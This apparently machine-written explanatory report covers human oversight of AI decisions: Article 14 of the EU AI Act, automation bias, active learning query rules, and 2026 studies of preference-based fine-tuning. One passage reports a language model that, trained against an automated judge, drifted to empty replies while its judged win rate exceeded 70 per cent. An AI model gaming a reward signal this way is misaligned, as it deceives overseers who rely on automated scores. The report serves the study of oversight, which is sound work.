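# Active learning and interpretable models as aids to human oversight of AI decisions

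## What is human oversight of an AI decision, and what gets in its way?

Human oversight of an AI system means that a person monitors the system while it is in use and has the ability and authority to correct its output, override it or stop it. Examples include a radiologist who rereads scans that a program has flagged and a loan officer who can reverse an automated refusal. The practice is much older than machine learning, and engineers and psychologists have studied it for decades in aviation, nuclear power and industrial production.

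AI makes two old difficulties much worse. A single system can make more decisions in a day than a team could check in a month, and the computation behind each decision is often too complex for anyone to follow. For the first difficulty, researchers have worked on active learning, in which the learning algorithm selects the examples that a person labels for training. In a related approach, deferral, a system in use hands selected decisions to a person. For the second, researchers have worked on interpretable models, whose own computation a person can follow.

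### Oversight in use and supervision in training

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as a deliberate activity that an organisation must assign to someone, so a person who just happens to be near the system does not count. It calls oversight effective when it makes harms less likely or less severe, which is a harder test than whether a reviewer was present. The least demanding form of oversight is taking over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. Error detection is more demanding because the person must notice a bad output and decide whether to override it. The most demanding form is complementarity, which the paper calls "synergy", where the person and system together do better than either would alone.

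Their definition also covers slower work, such as a developer who watches a model's accuracy decline over weeks and then retrains it. This overlaps with supervision during training, which is a different activity from oversight at the time of use. In training, a person labels an example with the right answer, and the algorithm adjusts the model to fit. No one is waiting for a decision on that example, but the label may slightly change thousands of later decisions. In oversight at the time of use, the person's judgment decides a live case.

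Both activities need the same experts, and both have too few of them. *Rapid Trust Calibration through Interpretable and Uncertainty-Aware AI* (Tomsett, Preece and colleagues, 2020) describes how this shortage affects training in a military coalition. The coalition's sensors may collect plenty of data as the situation changes, but its staff will not have time to clean and label it all for retraining. The models therefore keep running in conditions that their training data did not cover, which is when someone should be checking their output.

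### The five abilities in Article 14

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, contains a concrete list of what an overseer must be able to do. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider that builds a high-risk system must supply it to the deployer, the organisation that uses it, in such a way that the people assigned to oversight can:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations well enough to monitor it and deal with anomalies;
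- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on an output automatically or too much;
- interpret the output correctly, with the help of whatever interpretation tools exist;
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or halt it safely with a stop button or something similar.

The qualifier "as appropriate and proportionate" applies to the whole list. Overriding and stopping are partly engineering problems, which a provider can address by building a stop button. Understanding, interpretation and awareness of one's own bias are harder to ensure because they depend on the overseer's thinking. For remote biometric identification, the Act also forbids the deployer to act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This doubles the human effort per case, and EU or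 national lawmakers can waive the rule in policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider the effort disproportionate.

None of these duties applies to high-risk systems yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start date for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and set 2 August 2028 for AI covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I. The National Law Review gives employment, education and credit assessment as examples of Annex III uses, and medical devices as an example of products covered by Annex I. Legislators justified the delay by citing late technical standards and national authorities that member states had not yet set up. A system already on the market when the duties begin falls under them only if its design later changes significantly, but providers and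 deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

Automation bias can defeat oversight that meets every other item on the list. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) traces the concept to older research in settings such as aviation, where psychologists often understood it as a lapse or misplacement of attention. Automation bias is the only cognitive bias the Act names. The Act does not mention the opposite bias, algorithm aversion, although people who see an algorithm make a mistake can abandon it faster than they would a human adviser who made the same mistake.

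Laux and Ruschemeier also object that the duty to enable awareness of the bias falls on the provider, although the bias arises in the deployer's offices, under the deployer's workload and incentives. Deployers have a separate duty to choose competent overseers, but the awareness duty does not apply to deployers. It also looks difficult to enforce, because proving that a reviewer relied too heavily on a system requires establishing what an unbiased reviewer would have decided, which is impossible for many decisions. Even a reviewer who is aware of the bias may still succumb to it.

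### Scarce attention and opaque reasoning

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked twelve people with grading experience, in four groups, to check an AI system's marks on two exam exercises. Each exercise had 41 student answers, and the participants had 20 minutes in total, which is under 15 seconds an answer. Most of them started by regrading everything by hand and comparing their marks with the system's, but all four groups realized that this was not feasible. They then discussed checking only answers with zero or full points, where they guessed the system would do worst, or the answers of students on the edge of failing. Some chose the answers that were easiest or most fun to check.

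When asked to design a better interface, the groups wanted confidence scores and some view of how the system had reached its marks. One participant would "start with the things that AI has the lowest confidence in". These requests match the two remedies this report considers, and they came from people who had just worked without them. Faas and colleagues recorded the participants' experiences and wishes but did not measure whether such features helped anyone catch more grading errors.

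A made-up case puts numbers on the problem. Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions, 300 of them wrong, and a reviewer has time for 500. A random pick of 500 will contain about 15 errors, because 3 per cent of 500 is 15, and the other 285 go unseen however good the reviewer is. More generally:

errors caught = cases reviewed × share of those cases that are wrong × chance that the reviewer recognises a wrong one

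Better selection of cases for human review raises the share of reviewed cases that the AI got wrong. Readable reasoning is supposed to raise the chance that the reviewer recognizes those errors. The share of reviewed cases in which the reviewer catches an error is the product of these two quantities, so a failure in either one wastes the effort spent on the other.

Reviewers also overturn correct decisions. Gaube and colleagues warn that oversight can introduce inaccuracies and biases, which matters a good deal when errors are rare. The table assumes that the reviewer overturns 4 per cent of the correct decisions they review, and that a decent selection method puts 150 errors among the 500.

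| Cases in the pile | Errors the reviewer recognises | Errors corrected | Correct decisions overturned | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 15 errors | 60% | 9 | 19 | 310 |
| Random, 15 errors | 100% | 15 | 19 | 304 |
| Selected, 150 errors | 60% | 90 | 14 | 224 |
| Selected, 150 errors | 100% | 150 | 14 | 164 |

Reviewing randomly chosen cases does more harm than good, even if the reviewer recognises every error, because she also reviews 485 correct decisions and wrongly overturns 19 of them. This result depends heavily on how often she overturns correct decisions. If she recognises 60 per cent of errors, a random review breaks even when she wrongly overturns just under 2 per cent of correct decisions.

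Random review is still useful for estimating the overall error rate, which a selected set of cases can't provide. It can also find errors that selection misses. If the system's own confidence determines which cases reach the reviewer, the reviewer never sees decisions that are confident but wrong.

Recognition involves several steps. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal-detection task, in which the overseer gathers cues until they justify stepping in. The relevant cue has to be available, and the overseer has to notice it and interpret it correctly. An interpretable model mainly helps by supplying cues, and perhaps by helping the overseer interpret them, but it does little for an overseer who has stopped looking.

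### Labels, deferrals and explanations

A request for a training label can look identical on a screen to a request for a decision. Suppose a program that reads head scans shows a doctor an unclear image, and she must say whether there is a bleed. If her answer goes into the training set, she has supplied a label. Its value depends on how much it improves the model on future scans, and the patient may have gone home months ago. If her answer becomes the diagnosis, the program has deferred to her, which is useful only if she is more likely than the program to be right about this patient and can answer in time.

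One answer can serve for both labelling and deferral, but the best cases for one are not always the best for the other. Tomsett and colleagues use the standard distinction between epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge and can be reduced with more data, and aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from unpredictability in the matter itself and cannot. A scan from a type of machine missing from the training data is a good candidate for a label. A scan too blurred to show the difference between a bleed and a shadow will teach the model little, but it may be the right one to hand over if the doctor can examine the patient.

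Explanations that are part of a model should also be distinguished from those added afterward. In an interpretable model, such as a credit scorecard that adds fixed points for income and missed payments, the reasons are the calculation itself. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied to an opaque model, such as a heat map of the parts of an image that seem to have influenced the result, and it may not match what the model computed. Tomsett and colleagues report that many such techniques for neural networks are difficult to validate and that some fail basic sanity checks, which has led some researchers to accept only interpretable models for high-stakes decisions.

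The reply is that neural networks learn useful features directly from images, sound and text, features that people struggle to specify by hand, and that medicine and driving depend on such data. Article 14's wording about interpretation tools allows either approach, so it does not settle the dispute. The difference still matters in practice to the overseer, because a heat map that misstates the computation can reassure her about a wrong decision or make her distrust a right one.

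### Knowing what the system has learned, and what it has not

Tomsett and colleagues argue that an overseer needs both interpretability and uncertainty estimates for trust calibration, the process of matching one's trust in a system to how far it deserves trust. (Model calibration, by contrast, is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right.) Interpretability lets a person see what the system has learned, and an uncertainty estimate indicates the limits of that knowledge.

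They illustrate this with an analyst who watches a camera feed while a neural network classifies enemy vehicles. The explanation for one classification shows that the network relied on the camouflage pattern. The analyst knows that the enemy paints several patterns on the same kinds of vehicle, so she discounts the result. An uncertainty estimate might well have missed this error, because the network had seen the pattern in training. Later, a vehicle appears in a pattern the enemy has just introduced. The network reports high epistemic uncertainty, so the analyst knows to distrust its answer. Here an explanation alone could mislead her, because the network is mapping the image to a meaningless region of its internal representation.

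The example shows that the two kinds of information can catch different errors, but it is less certain that people need both. Tomsett and colleagues call their scenario "somewhat contrived", and they ran no experiment. Their argument also concerns calibrating trust quickly in unfamiliar systems, with no time for practice; a radiologist who has used one tool for years may have learned where it fails without either aid. They concede that people reason badly with probabilities, that a survey they cite found no systematic studies of how epistemic uncertainty affects decisions, and that explanations sometimes make people too trusting. The case for combining the remedies therefore began as a plausible design argument that needed testing on people.

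### Conditions that no model design supplies

Faas and colleagues adopt four requirements for effective oversight from Sterz and colleagues: the overseer has the power to intervene, enough knowledge to see when to do so, control over her own conduct (she is not exhausted, for example) and the intention to do the job properly. Active learning and interpretable models help mostly with knowledge. Even a system that selected cases perfectly and explained each one faithfully would do little for the other three, which depend largely on the employer.

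According to Gaube and colleagues, overseers need permission to act, the skill to intervene, and enough time and staff for the number of interventions the system requires. They also need training in how the particular system fails. People are poor at long stretches of passive watching, and productivity targets that reward quick acceptance of outputs push them towards the bias that Article 14 warns about. Where these conditions are missing, the result can be an illusion of control, in which a named overseer takes the blame for failures she could not have prevented. The framework grew out of a 2025 research seminar, and its support is conceptual. Its template helped to organise the analysis of four cases, but nobody has shown that filling it in reduces harm. Applying it did reveal a flaw in the hiring case, where two people formally shared the overseer's role and each could assume that the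 other was responsible.

Skill may be the hardest condition to maintain. Gaube and colleagues point out that people who hand their work to an AI system get less practice at that work, and so may lose the expertise they need to oversee the system. Deferral could make this worse. If the program keeps all the routine scans and passes on only the difficult ones, the doctor has to read the hard cases without the daily practice on ordinary ones that taught her how.

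## How does a learning system choose which cases to ask a person about?

Some labels improve a model far more than others, and active learning tries to ask a person only for those. A hospital might have 100,000 unlabelled head scans and a radiologist for two afternoons a week. If she labels randomly chosen scans, she will spend most of her time confirming what the model already gets right. An active learning algorithm scores each scan by how much her label would probably improve the model, and she labels the highest-scoring ones. Statisticians study much the same problem, which they call optimal experimental design.

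### The pool-based loop

The usual arrangement starts with a few labelled cases and a large pool of unlabelled ones, and then repeats these steps:

1. Train a model on the labelled cases.
2. Run the model on every case in the pool and compute a score for how useful each label would be.
3. Put the highest-scoring case to a person. This is the query.
4. Move the case, with the person's answer, from the pool to the training set.
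5. Retrain the model and go back to step 2, until the labelling budget runs out.

The algorithm usually sends queries in batches so that a radiologist, for example, doesn't have to wait while a network retrains after every scan. But the fifty highest-scoring scans may be near-copies of one another, in which case labeling the other 49 adds little after the first. Batch methods therefore also spread the queries over different kinds of case.

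Some variants have no pool of cases to choose from. In a stream, cases arrive one at a time and the algorithm must immediately decide whether to query each one. In query synthesis, the algorithm makes up a case, which can produce nonsense, such as a set of blood results that no living patient could have.

### How to score a case

Uncertainty sampling picks the case on which the current model is least sure. Slides from a University of British Columbia reading group, *Active Learning*, give three ways to measure this from the model's label probabilities. Here y₁ and y₂ are the most probable and second most probable labels for a case x:

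- least confidence: 1 − P(y₁ | x), where higher means less sure;
- margin: P(y₁ | x) − P(y₂ | x), where lower means less sure;
- label entropy: −Σ P(y | x) log₂ P(y | x), summed over all labels, where higher means less sure.

With only two possible labels, all three pick the case closest to 50–50. With more labels they can differ, as these made-up probabilities show.

| | Bleed | Tumour | Normal | Least confidence | Margin | Entropy |
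|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scan A | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 1.12 bits |
| Scan B | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 1.54 bits |

The margin rule selects scan A, where the model can't distinguish a bleed from a tumour. The other two rules select scan B, where the model hasn't ruled out any diagnosis.

Query by committee uses several models instead of one. A University of Maryland lecture, *Active Learning* (2014), describes the procedure: train every member on the labels collected so far, let each vote on every case in the pool, and query the case with the most disagreement. The members must differ somehow, and a common trick is to train each on a different random resample of the data. They can be neural networks, or small decision trees that a person can read. The lecture measures disagreement by vote entropy, where C is the number of members and V(y) the number that vote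 for label y:

vote entropy = −Σ (V(y) / C) log₂ (V(y) / C)

A committee of ten that splits 5–5 scores 1 bit, a 9–1 split scores 0.47, and a unanimous vote scores 0. *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021) uses a simpler measure for questions with two answers, p(1 − p), where p is the share of members that vote for one answer. It gives 0.25 for the 5–5 split and 0.09 for the 9–1 split, so it ranks cases in the same order.

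Both methods can waste queries on cases that nobody could settle. Suppose all ten committee members give a blurred scan a 50 per cent chance of showing a bleed, while for another scan five members give 99 per cent and five give 1 per cent. The average prediction is 50 per cent for both scans, so uncertainty sampling on the average ranks them equally. But a label for the second scan would be strong evidence against half the committee, whereas a label for the blurred scan would not show any member to be wrong.

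Expected information gain captures this difference. It is the amount by which an answer should reduce uncertainty about the model's parameters, and with a committee one can estimate it as

information gain ≈ entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the members' predictions

The blurred scan scores 1 − 1 = 0 bits and the disputed one scores 1 − 0.08 = 0.92. The measure subtracts the aleatoric uncertainty, which no label can reduce, and leaves the epistemic part. Vote entropy often gives a similar ranking, but it counts only votes. If five members give the blurred scan 51 per cent and five give it 49, they split 5–5 and the scan scores the full 1 bit.

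Computing exact information gain is infeasible for large networks. *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* approximates it with several trained networks, or with one network whose predictions vary because the software randomly switches off parts of it. Even an exact calculation would measure how much the system learns about its parameters, some of which hardly affect any decision that matters.

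### Ten questions instead of a thousand

The standard example of how active learning reduces the number of questions a person must answer is a search for a cut-off. In this example, 1,000 patients are numbered from lowest to highest by the level of some substance in their blood. Everyone above an unknown level is ill, everyone below it is healthy, and a doctor can determine which is true of any one patient. The system first asks about patient 500. If he is healthy, the 499 patients below him must be healthy too, so the system next asks about patient 750. Each answer halves the remaining range, and because 2¹⁰ is 1,024, about ten queries are enough to find the cut-off and label all 1,000 patients correctly.

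Testing patients at random takes far more tests than binary search. To find the exact cut-off, the doctor must happen to test both the last healthy patient and the first ill one, and she has to test about 950 people for a 90 per cent chance of doing so. If she only needs to narrow the cut-off to a range of ten patients, random testing takes around 200 tests, compared with seven for binary search.

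A method's label complexity is the number of labels it needs to reach a given accuracy. For cut-offs, active learning reduces it from roughly 1/ε to roughly log(1/ε), where ε is the acceptable error. No method could do better here, because ten yes-or-no answers have 1,024 possible patterns and nine have only 512, too few to tell apart the 1,001 places where the cut-off could be.

### Where the saving disappears

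Much of this advantage disappears if the doctor sometimes answers wrongly. If she is wrong one time in ten, the chance that all ten of her answers are right is 0.9¹⁰, or 35 per cent, and one wrong answer can permanently send the search into the wrong half. Asking each question five times and taking the majority answer raises the chance of success to about 92 per cent. This takes 50 queries, which is still a small number, but the 92 per cent figure assumes that her mistakes are independent, and a doctor who misreads a scan once may well misread it again.

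The noise is also rarely uniform. Doctors disagree about patients close to the cut-off, and binary search quickly selects those patients. The number of repeats needed grows with the inverse square of the margin by which the doctor's accuracy exceeds 50 per cent, so a case she gets right 51 per cent of the time needs about a hundred times as many answers as one she gets right 60 per cent of the time.

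A wrong model class causes errors that are harder to detect. Suppose that very low levels of the substance also mean illness, so that patients 1 to 50 are ill as well as everyone from 701 up. Binary search queries patient 500, who is healthy, and then never queries anyone with a lower number. Every answer it gets is consistent with a single cut-off at 700, so it settles there and misclassifies 50 people. A hundred random labels would have included about five of them. More queries near 700 don't help, because the mistake is assuming that there is only one cut-off.

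For some problems, no method of choosing cases can guarantee fewer questions. Suppose at most one of the 1,000 patients has a rare condition unrelated to the blood level. Each "healthy" answer rules out one patient and gives no information about the rest, so in the worst case any strategy must test all of them. Searching for rare, unrelated errors in an AI system can be more like this than like searching for a cut-off.

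### Confident errors and skewed samples

The low-level patients illustrate the failure that matters most for oversight, which is that confident errors are not selected during training, just as they are not selected in the review of live decisions. Suppose every bleed in a program's first training set was large, and the program now gives scans with small bleeds a 98 per cent chance of being normal. Those scans are at the bottom of the ranking, so the radiologist never labels them, and the retrained model makes the same mistake and ranks them at the bottom again. A committee helps if its members disagree about small bleeds, but they may not, because they all learned from the same set of large ones.

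The obvious protection is to reserve part of the budget for random queries. If small bleeds make up 2 per cent of the pool, 50 random queries have a 64 per cent chance of including at least one. Labelling that one scan may lower the model's confidence on similar scans enough for the ordinary rule to start selecting them. The drawback is that most of the 50 labels will improve the model very little.

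Selected labels also give a skewed estimate of the system's error rate, as selected reviews do. Statisticians can correct for this if they know each case's chance of selection, for example by counting a scan that had a 1 per cent chance as 100 scans. The correction fails for cases that had no chance of selection, which includes most of the pool when the system always picks the top-ranked cases. A randomly chosen test set, kept out of the active learning loop, is therefore a better way to measure the finished model's accuracy.

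The same dependence undermines statistical guarantees. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, present an algorithm that chooses questions in rounds, based on earlier answers. Their confidence bound holds only if the choice of questions does not depend on the answers, so the algorithm finishes by asking annotators all the questions again and fitting the final model to the new answers. This roughly doubles the number of labels in the main phase, and few people who run annotation projects would choose to pay for the extra labels.

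### Annotators who err, tire or refuse

Textbook active learning assumes a single expert who is always right, always answers and charges the same for every case. None of these assumptions holds for real annotators, and the way cases are selected can add to the problem. Cases near a model's decision boundary are often hard for people too, so the queries concentrate on the cases that people label most slowly and least reliably. Papers on active learning usually measure cost by the number of labels, but a hospital pays for annotators' time, and a hundred selected scans may take longer to label than two hundred random ones.

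If the radiologist skips the scans she can't read, the training set will still lack the kind of example the algorithm selected, and the same scans will come up again in the next round unless someone removes them from the pool. Letting her answer "can't tell" at least records that the scan itself is difficult. She could also pass the scan to a colleague, but then someone has to decide which colleague to ask.

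Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, survey ways to choose the annotator as well as the question. Their setting is the comparison, a query that shows two answers and asks which is better. In the standard model, each answer has a hidden quality or reward r, and

P(annotator prefers answer 1) = σ(β (r₁ − r₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The number β measures how reliably the annotator's choices follow the rewards. If the rewards of two answers differ by 1, an annotator picks the better answer 57 per cent of the time with β = 0.3, 73 per cent with β = 1 and 95 per cent with β = 3. At that difference, one choice by the annotator with β = 3 gives about as much Fisher information (a standard statistical measure of how much an observation reveals) as two choices by the one with β = 1 or 18 by the one with β = 0.3.

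When one answer is much better, the middle annotator can become more informative than the careful one. At a difference of 3, the careful annotator is right 99.99 per cent of the time, so her choice reveals almost nothing about *how much* better the answer is. The middle annotator's occasional mistakes reveal more. Because the best person to ask depends on the comparison, some methods choose the person and the comparison together.

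A single β per person is a crude summary because, as Liu and colleagues note, someone may be reliable on some kinds of prompt and much less so on others. They cite methods that let β vary. It would be more worrying for oversight if a person with unusual values were given the same β as a careless one.

An annotator who consistently disagrees with the majority will get a low β, and an algorithm that selects for high β will stop asking her. Liu and colleagues treat this as an open problem, because someone has to decide whether the model should learn an average preference, a subgroup's preference or each person's own.

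### Preference queries before language models

Comparisons became important because people can often tell which of two behaviours is better even when they cannot write down a rule for good behaviour. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used comparisons to train agents in simulated robotics and Atari games. People chose the better clip from pairs of short clips, and these choices were used to train a reward model, a network that predicts how good a person would find a behaviour. The agent then learned to behave in ways that the reward model scored highly.

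Their selection rule was a form of query by committee. They sampled a large number of pairs of clips, had several reward models predict the preferred clip in each, and asked a person about the pairs on which the predictions varied most. They called this "a crude approximation" and reported that in some tasks it made performance worse. They wanted to choose pairs by the expected value of the information in each answer, but left that to later work.

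Later tests of similar rules in simulated control tasks mostly favoured selection, though by varying amounts. In *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022), disagreement sampling helped a simulated robot arm open a drawer but made no difference in some other tasks. In *Uni-RLHF* (2024), with 100 crowd-sourced labels per experiment, disagreement sampling beat random sampling but required several rounds of training.

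*Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) suggests a possible reason for the unevenness. In a simulated running task, disagreement sampling scored 41.6 against 34.2 for random queries when both started from 50 random comparisons. The advantage was smaller when they started from 25 or 100. The paper's explanation is that 25 comparisons are too few to train a committee whose disagreements are informative, while 100 are enough to train a good reward model without selection. If that is right, selection helps most when the amount of initial data falls between these two extremes, and nobody knows beforehand where that range lies. The result comes from one environment, though.

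The design of the question may matter more than the choice of case. *LEMUR* (2026) compared uniform sampling with picking the most uncertain pairs from a pool ten times larger, and found that picking uncertain pairs gave a modest gain. Changing the length of behaviour that each query covered made much more difference.

### Two studies of language models that seem to disagree

Developers of language models use comparisons in the same way. An annotator sees two answers to a prompt and picks one, and the choices train either a reward model or the language model itself. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model without a separate reward model, by raising the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. Two papers from 2026 tested whether active selection reduces the number of comparisons needed, and reached opposite main conclusions.

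In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) report comparable or better results with as little as one-sixth of the labelled data. For each prompt, 30 language models from 12 families write an answer. A committee of small networks predicts each answer's reward and estimates how uncertain that prediction is, and a selection rule picks two answers. A large language model, not a person, then scores both for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and how well they follow instructions, and the answer with the higher average score is labelled as preferred. The committee is retrained on the new labels before the next batch.

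The team ran this with several selection rules and used each resulting dataset to train the same 8-billion-parameter model with DPO and, separately, a reward model. The table gives the gains over the untrained starting point. The team estimates that differences below 0.008 for the fine-tuned model and 0.02 for the reward model could be due to chance.

| Pair selected for each prompt | Answers judged per prompt | Gain, fine-tuned model | Gain, reward model |
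|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 2 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Most uncertain comparison (InfoMax) | 2 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Two answers likely to be the best (DTS) | 2 | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| Likely best against likely worst (DRTS) | 2 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality (DeltaUCB) | 2 | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| Best and worst after judging all answers (MaxMin) | 30 | 0.111 | 0.318 |
| Large model's answer against a small model's (DeltaQwen) | 0 | 0.137 | 0.100 |

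Choosing comparisons purely by uncertainty did worse than random choice for fine-tuning and no better, within the margin of error, for the reward model. Choosing those with a large predicted gap in quality worked. With the two rules Melikidze and colleagues propose for doing this, 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons gave better fine-tuned models than 60,000 random ones, at most one-sixth as many. The reduction was much smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 comparisons to match training on the full set without active selection.

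DeltaQwen, in the last row of the table, weakens the case for active learning because it gets the highest fine-tuning score without using a judge. It always treats the answer from a 32-billion-parameter model as better than the answer from a 0.6-billion-parameter model in the same family. Melikidze and colleagues point out that one benchmark accounts for much of its lead, that it trains poor reward models and that it does badly with two alternatives to DPO. Still, the result suggests that much of the benefit in fine-tuning comes from the contrast between the answers and rather little from the judge's verdict. Active learning also reduces only the number of labels needed, since the pipeline has to generate 30 answers for every prompt.

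*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports little or no benefit from active selection in online DPO, where the model being trained writes the candidate answers, so the candidates change as it learns. The active rule first chose the prompts on which the model's answers were most unpredictable, then the pairs of answers with the largest gap in reward, as implied by the model's own probabilities. The researchers trained four models of up to 7 billion parameters, with labels from three reward models and from OpenAI's GPT-5 family.

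With the stronger judges, active selection tied with random selection or did worse. On a harmlessness task with GPT-5-mini as judge, Qwen3-1.7B beat its starting version in 85 per cent of comparisons after training with random selection and in 66 per cent after training with active selection. A cycle of querying and updating took 181 seconds with active selection and 9 seconds with random selection.

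Active selection did seem to help in one situation. In Oh and colleagues' detailed results for Gemma-2B, with the safety reward model Beaver as judge, benchmark accuracy fell by an average of 9.6 percentage points after random selection and stayed level after active selection. There were only three runs of each, and the standard deviation after random selection was 15.9 points, about what one collapsed run and two healthy ones would give. Oh and colleagues report in their abstract that active selection was not significantly better than random selection at preventing a collapse in general ability, but they suggest in the paper that it may reduce variance in fragile set-ups, which seems a fair reading of so few runs.

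One of the collapses shows what an automated annotator can miss. As Gemma-2B trained against Beaver, its answers became shorter, until all 16 sampled prompts produced empty replies. By then, its win rate according to the judge was above 70 per cent. A person reading a handful of those replies would have stopped the run.

The designs differ in several ways that could explain the results.

| | Melikidze and colleagues | Oh and colleagues |
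|---|---|---|
| Source of candidate answers | 30 different models | The model in training |
| What the rule selects | A pair of answers for every prompt | Prompts, then pairs of answers |
| Basis of the predicted gap | A committee trained on the labels so far | The model's own probabilities |
| Source of labels | A large language model | Reward models and GPT-5 models |
| Size of trained model | 8 billion parameters | 1.7 to 7 billion parameters |
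| Main measure | Benchmark scores | Win rate over the starting model, and benchmark scores |

The most important difference seems to be where the candidates come from. Thirty models of very different ability produce both good and bad answers to the same prompt, so there are pairs with a large gap to select. A single model's answers to one prompt resemble each other. Oh and colleagues also selected for large gaps, but their pool probably contained few, and they measured the gaps with the same model whose errors the labels were supposed to correct. They offer the related explanation that answers from the current model are already so suitable for training that a random pair does nearly as well as a selected one.

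The papers also agree more than their titles suggest, because in both, rules that relied on uncertainty failed to beat random choice in fine-tuning. Neither team ran a direct test, which would apply the rules of Melikidze and colleagues to candidates from a single model in training. Oh and colleagues tried only one active rule and leave open what happens in models of 70 billion parameters or more.

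Both studies measure how many machine judgments a selection rule can save. Neither queried people, and the savings in human effort may differ. People can presumably judge large gaps quickly, so a rule that favours them might reduce the time people spend by even more than it reduces the number of labels. It would also give people little say over close calls.

### How many comparisons are enough?

Zhao and Jun reach an apparently opposite conclusion, that near-ties are the informative pairs to query, because their goal is different. They start with a fixed set of pairs and want a reward model that, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, predicts the preferred answer correctly for every pair, including near-ties. Obvious pairs need few labels, so most of the labels should go to the close ones. DPO instead aims to push a model towards good answers, and a near-tie gives only a faint and often mistaken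 indication of the direction.

Many earlier methods query the pair whose reward difference they have estimated least precisely. Zhao and Jun object that precision is beside the point once the sign is clear. If the estimated difference is 3, give or take 2, the first answer is better and another label is wasted, even though the interval is wide. If it is 0.2, give or take 0.5, either answer could be better. Their simpler algorithm queries the pair with the highest value of

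remaining uncertainty = half-width of the confidence interval − |estimated difference|

which is −1 for the first pair and 0.3 for the second.

They prove that this can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. Suppose there are d unrelated pairs, all with a clear preference except one, where the reward difference is a small number ε. A method that equalises precision keeps labelling every pair until it has resolved the hardest, which takes on the order of d/ε² labels. Their method stops labelling the easy pairs early and needs on the order of d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, which means that annotators prefer the better answer in the hardest pair 52.5 per cent of the time, the totals are 10,000 and 200 labels, ignoring constants and logarithms. Both methods need on the order of 1/ε² labels for the hardest pair, because a near-tie takes many labels to resolve however the questions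 are chosen.

For their more elaborate algorithm, the one that repeats its questions at the end, Zhao and Jun prove an upper bound on label complexity that depends on the particular set of pairs. The leading term is governed by

ρ* = min over allocations of labels, max over pairs of (variance of the estimated difference / true difference²)

An allocation divides the labels among the pairs, and ρ* describes the hardest pair under the best possible allocation. The paper also proves a lower bound for any method with the same guarantee, and shows that ρ* exceeds it by at most a constant factor. This factor depends on how often annotators agree on the pair with the clearest preference, and is about 19 if they agree 99.3 per cent of the time. The full upper bound contains further terms, including one for a warm-up phase, so only the leading term is shown to be near-optimal.

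All of this assumes that a true reward exists, that it is a linear function of the features, and that no pair is an exact tie. The low-level patients in the blood test show what can happen when such an assumption fails. Zhao and Jun tested the simpler algorithm on a dataset of preferences about helpful and harmless answers from the AI company Anthropic, where they could not know whether the assumptions held. They kept a small language model frozen and trained only a linear layer on its outputs, with 50 queries per batch. Averaged over 50 runs, their rule led to better predictions of held-out preferences than random sampling and four other selection methods. Uncertainty sampling started slowly but almost caught up. When they used the reward models to pick the best of eight answers, two automated judges also favoured their rule, although some of the confidence intervals included zero.

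### When a model labels its own training data

In the experiments so far, a case without a label stayed out of training. Developers can also let the model supply the missing labels, and then it matters much more which cases a person is asked about. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied this with mathematics and logic problems in *When Self-Belief Misleads*. The model answers each problem several times, the most common answer becomes the label, and training rewards the responses that match it.

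Accuracy rose at first and then fell sharply. Before each fall, the share of correct self-made labels had been declining because the model learned from its wrong majority answers and gave them more often, which produced more wrong labels. When Wang and colleagues removed the wrong labels from training, performance stayed stable, which suggests that those labels were the main cause.

Their remedy is to buy correct answers for 20 per cent of the problems and to choose those problems carefully. The training method compares responses within a group, so each response gets a positive or negative weight (its advantage) according to how its reward compares with the group's average. Wang and colleagues score a problem by the distance between the weights under the true label, A, and under the self-made label, Ã:

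corrective advantage gap = ‖A − Ã‖

Suppose a model answers a problem eight times, giving 12 five times, 15 twice and 9 once. If 12 is right, the gap is zero and a label would change nothing. If 15 is right, the gap is about 5.3, because training on the majority answer would reward the five wrong responses and penalize the two right ones. If none of the answers is right, the gap is about 2.8. Labels are most valuable for problems where the model gives the right answer, but less often than a wrong one.

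Wang and colleagues compared ways of choosing problems, computing this gap from the true answers. Choosing by the gap improved performance most, while choosing at random or by the spread of responses still ended in collapse. In real use the true answer is unknown before the query, so their system, CARE, relies on predictions from two small classifiers. If the first predicts that the majority answer is right, CARE keeps the self-made label. The second estimates the gap for the remaining problems, and CARE requests labels for those with the highest estimates and drops the rest from training. The researchers report that this consistently outperformed training on self-made labels alone and came much closer to the performance of training on a full set of true labels. The problems had checkable answers, however, and a person's judgment of an essay or a diagnosis would add the noise discussed earlier.

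Under this definition, the gap is zero when all eight responses give the same wrong answer, because every response then gets the same reward under either label and all the weights are zero. Even a rule with access to the truth would not request that label, since this training method could learn nothing from it. The people in charge would at least learn from a random query that the error exists.

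## When should a deployed system hand a decision to a person?

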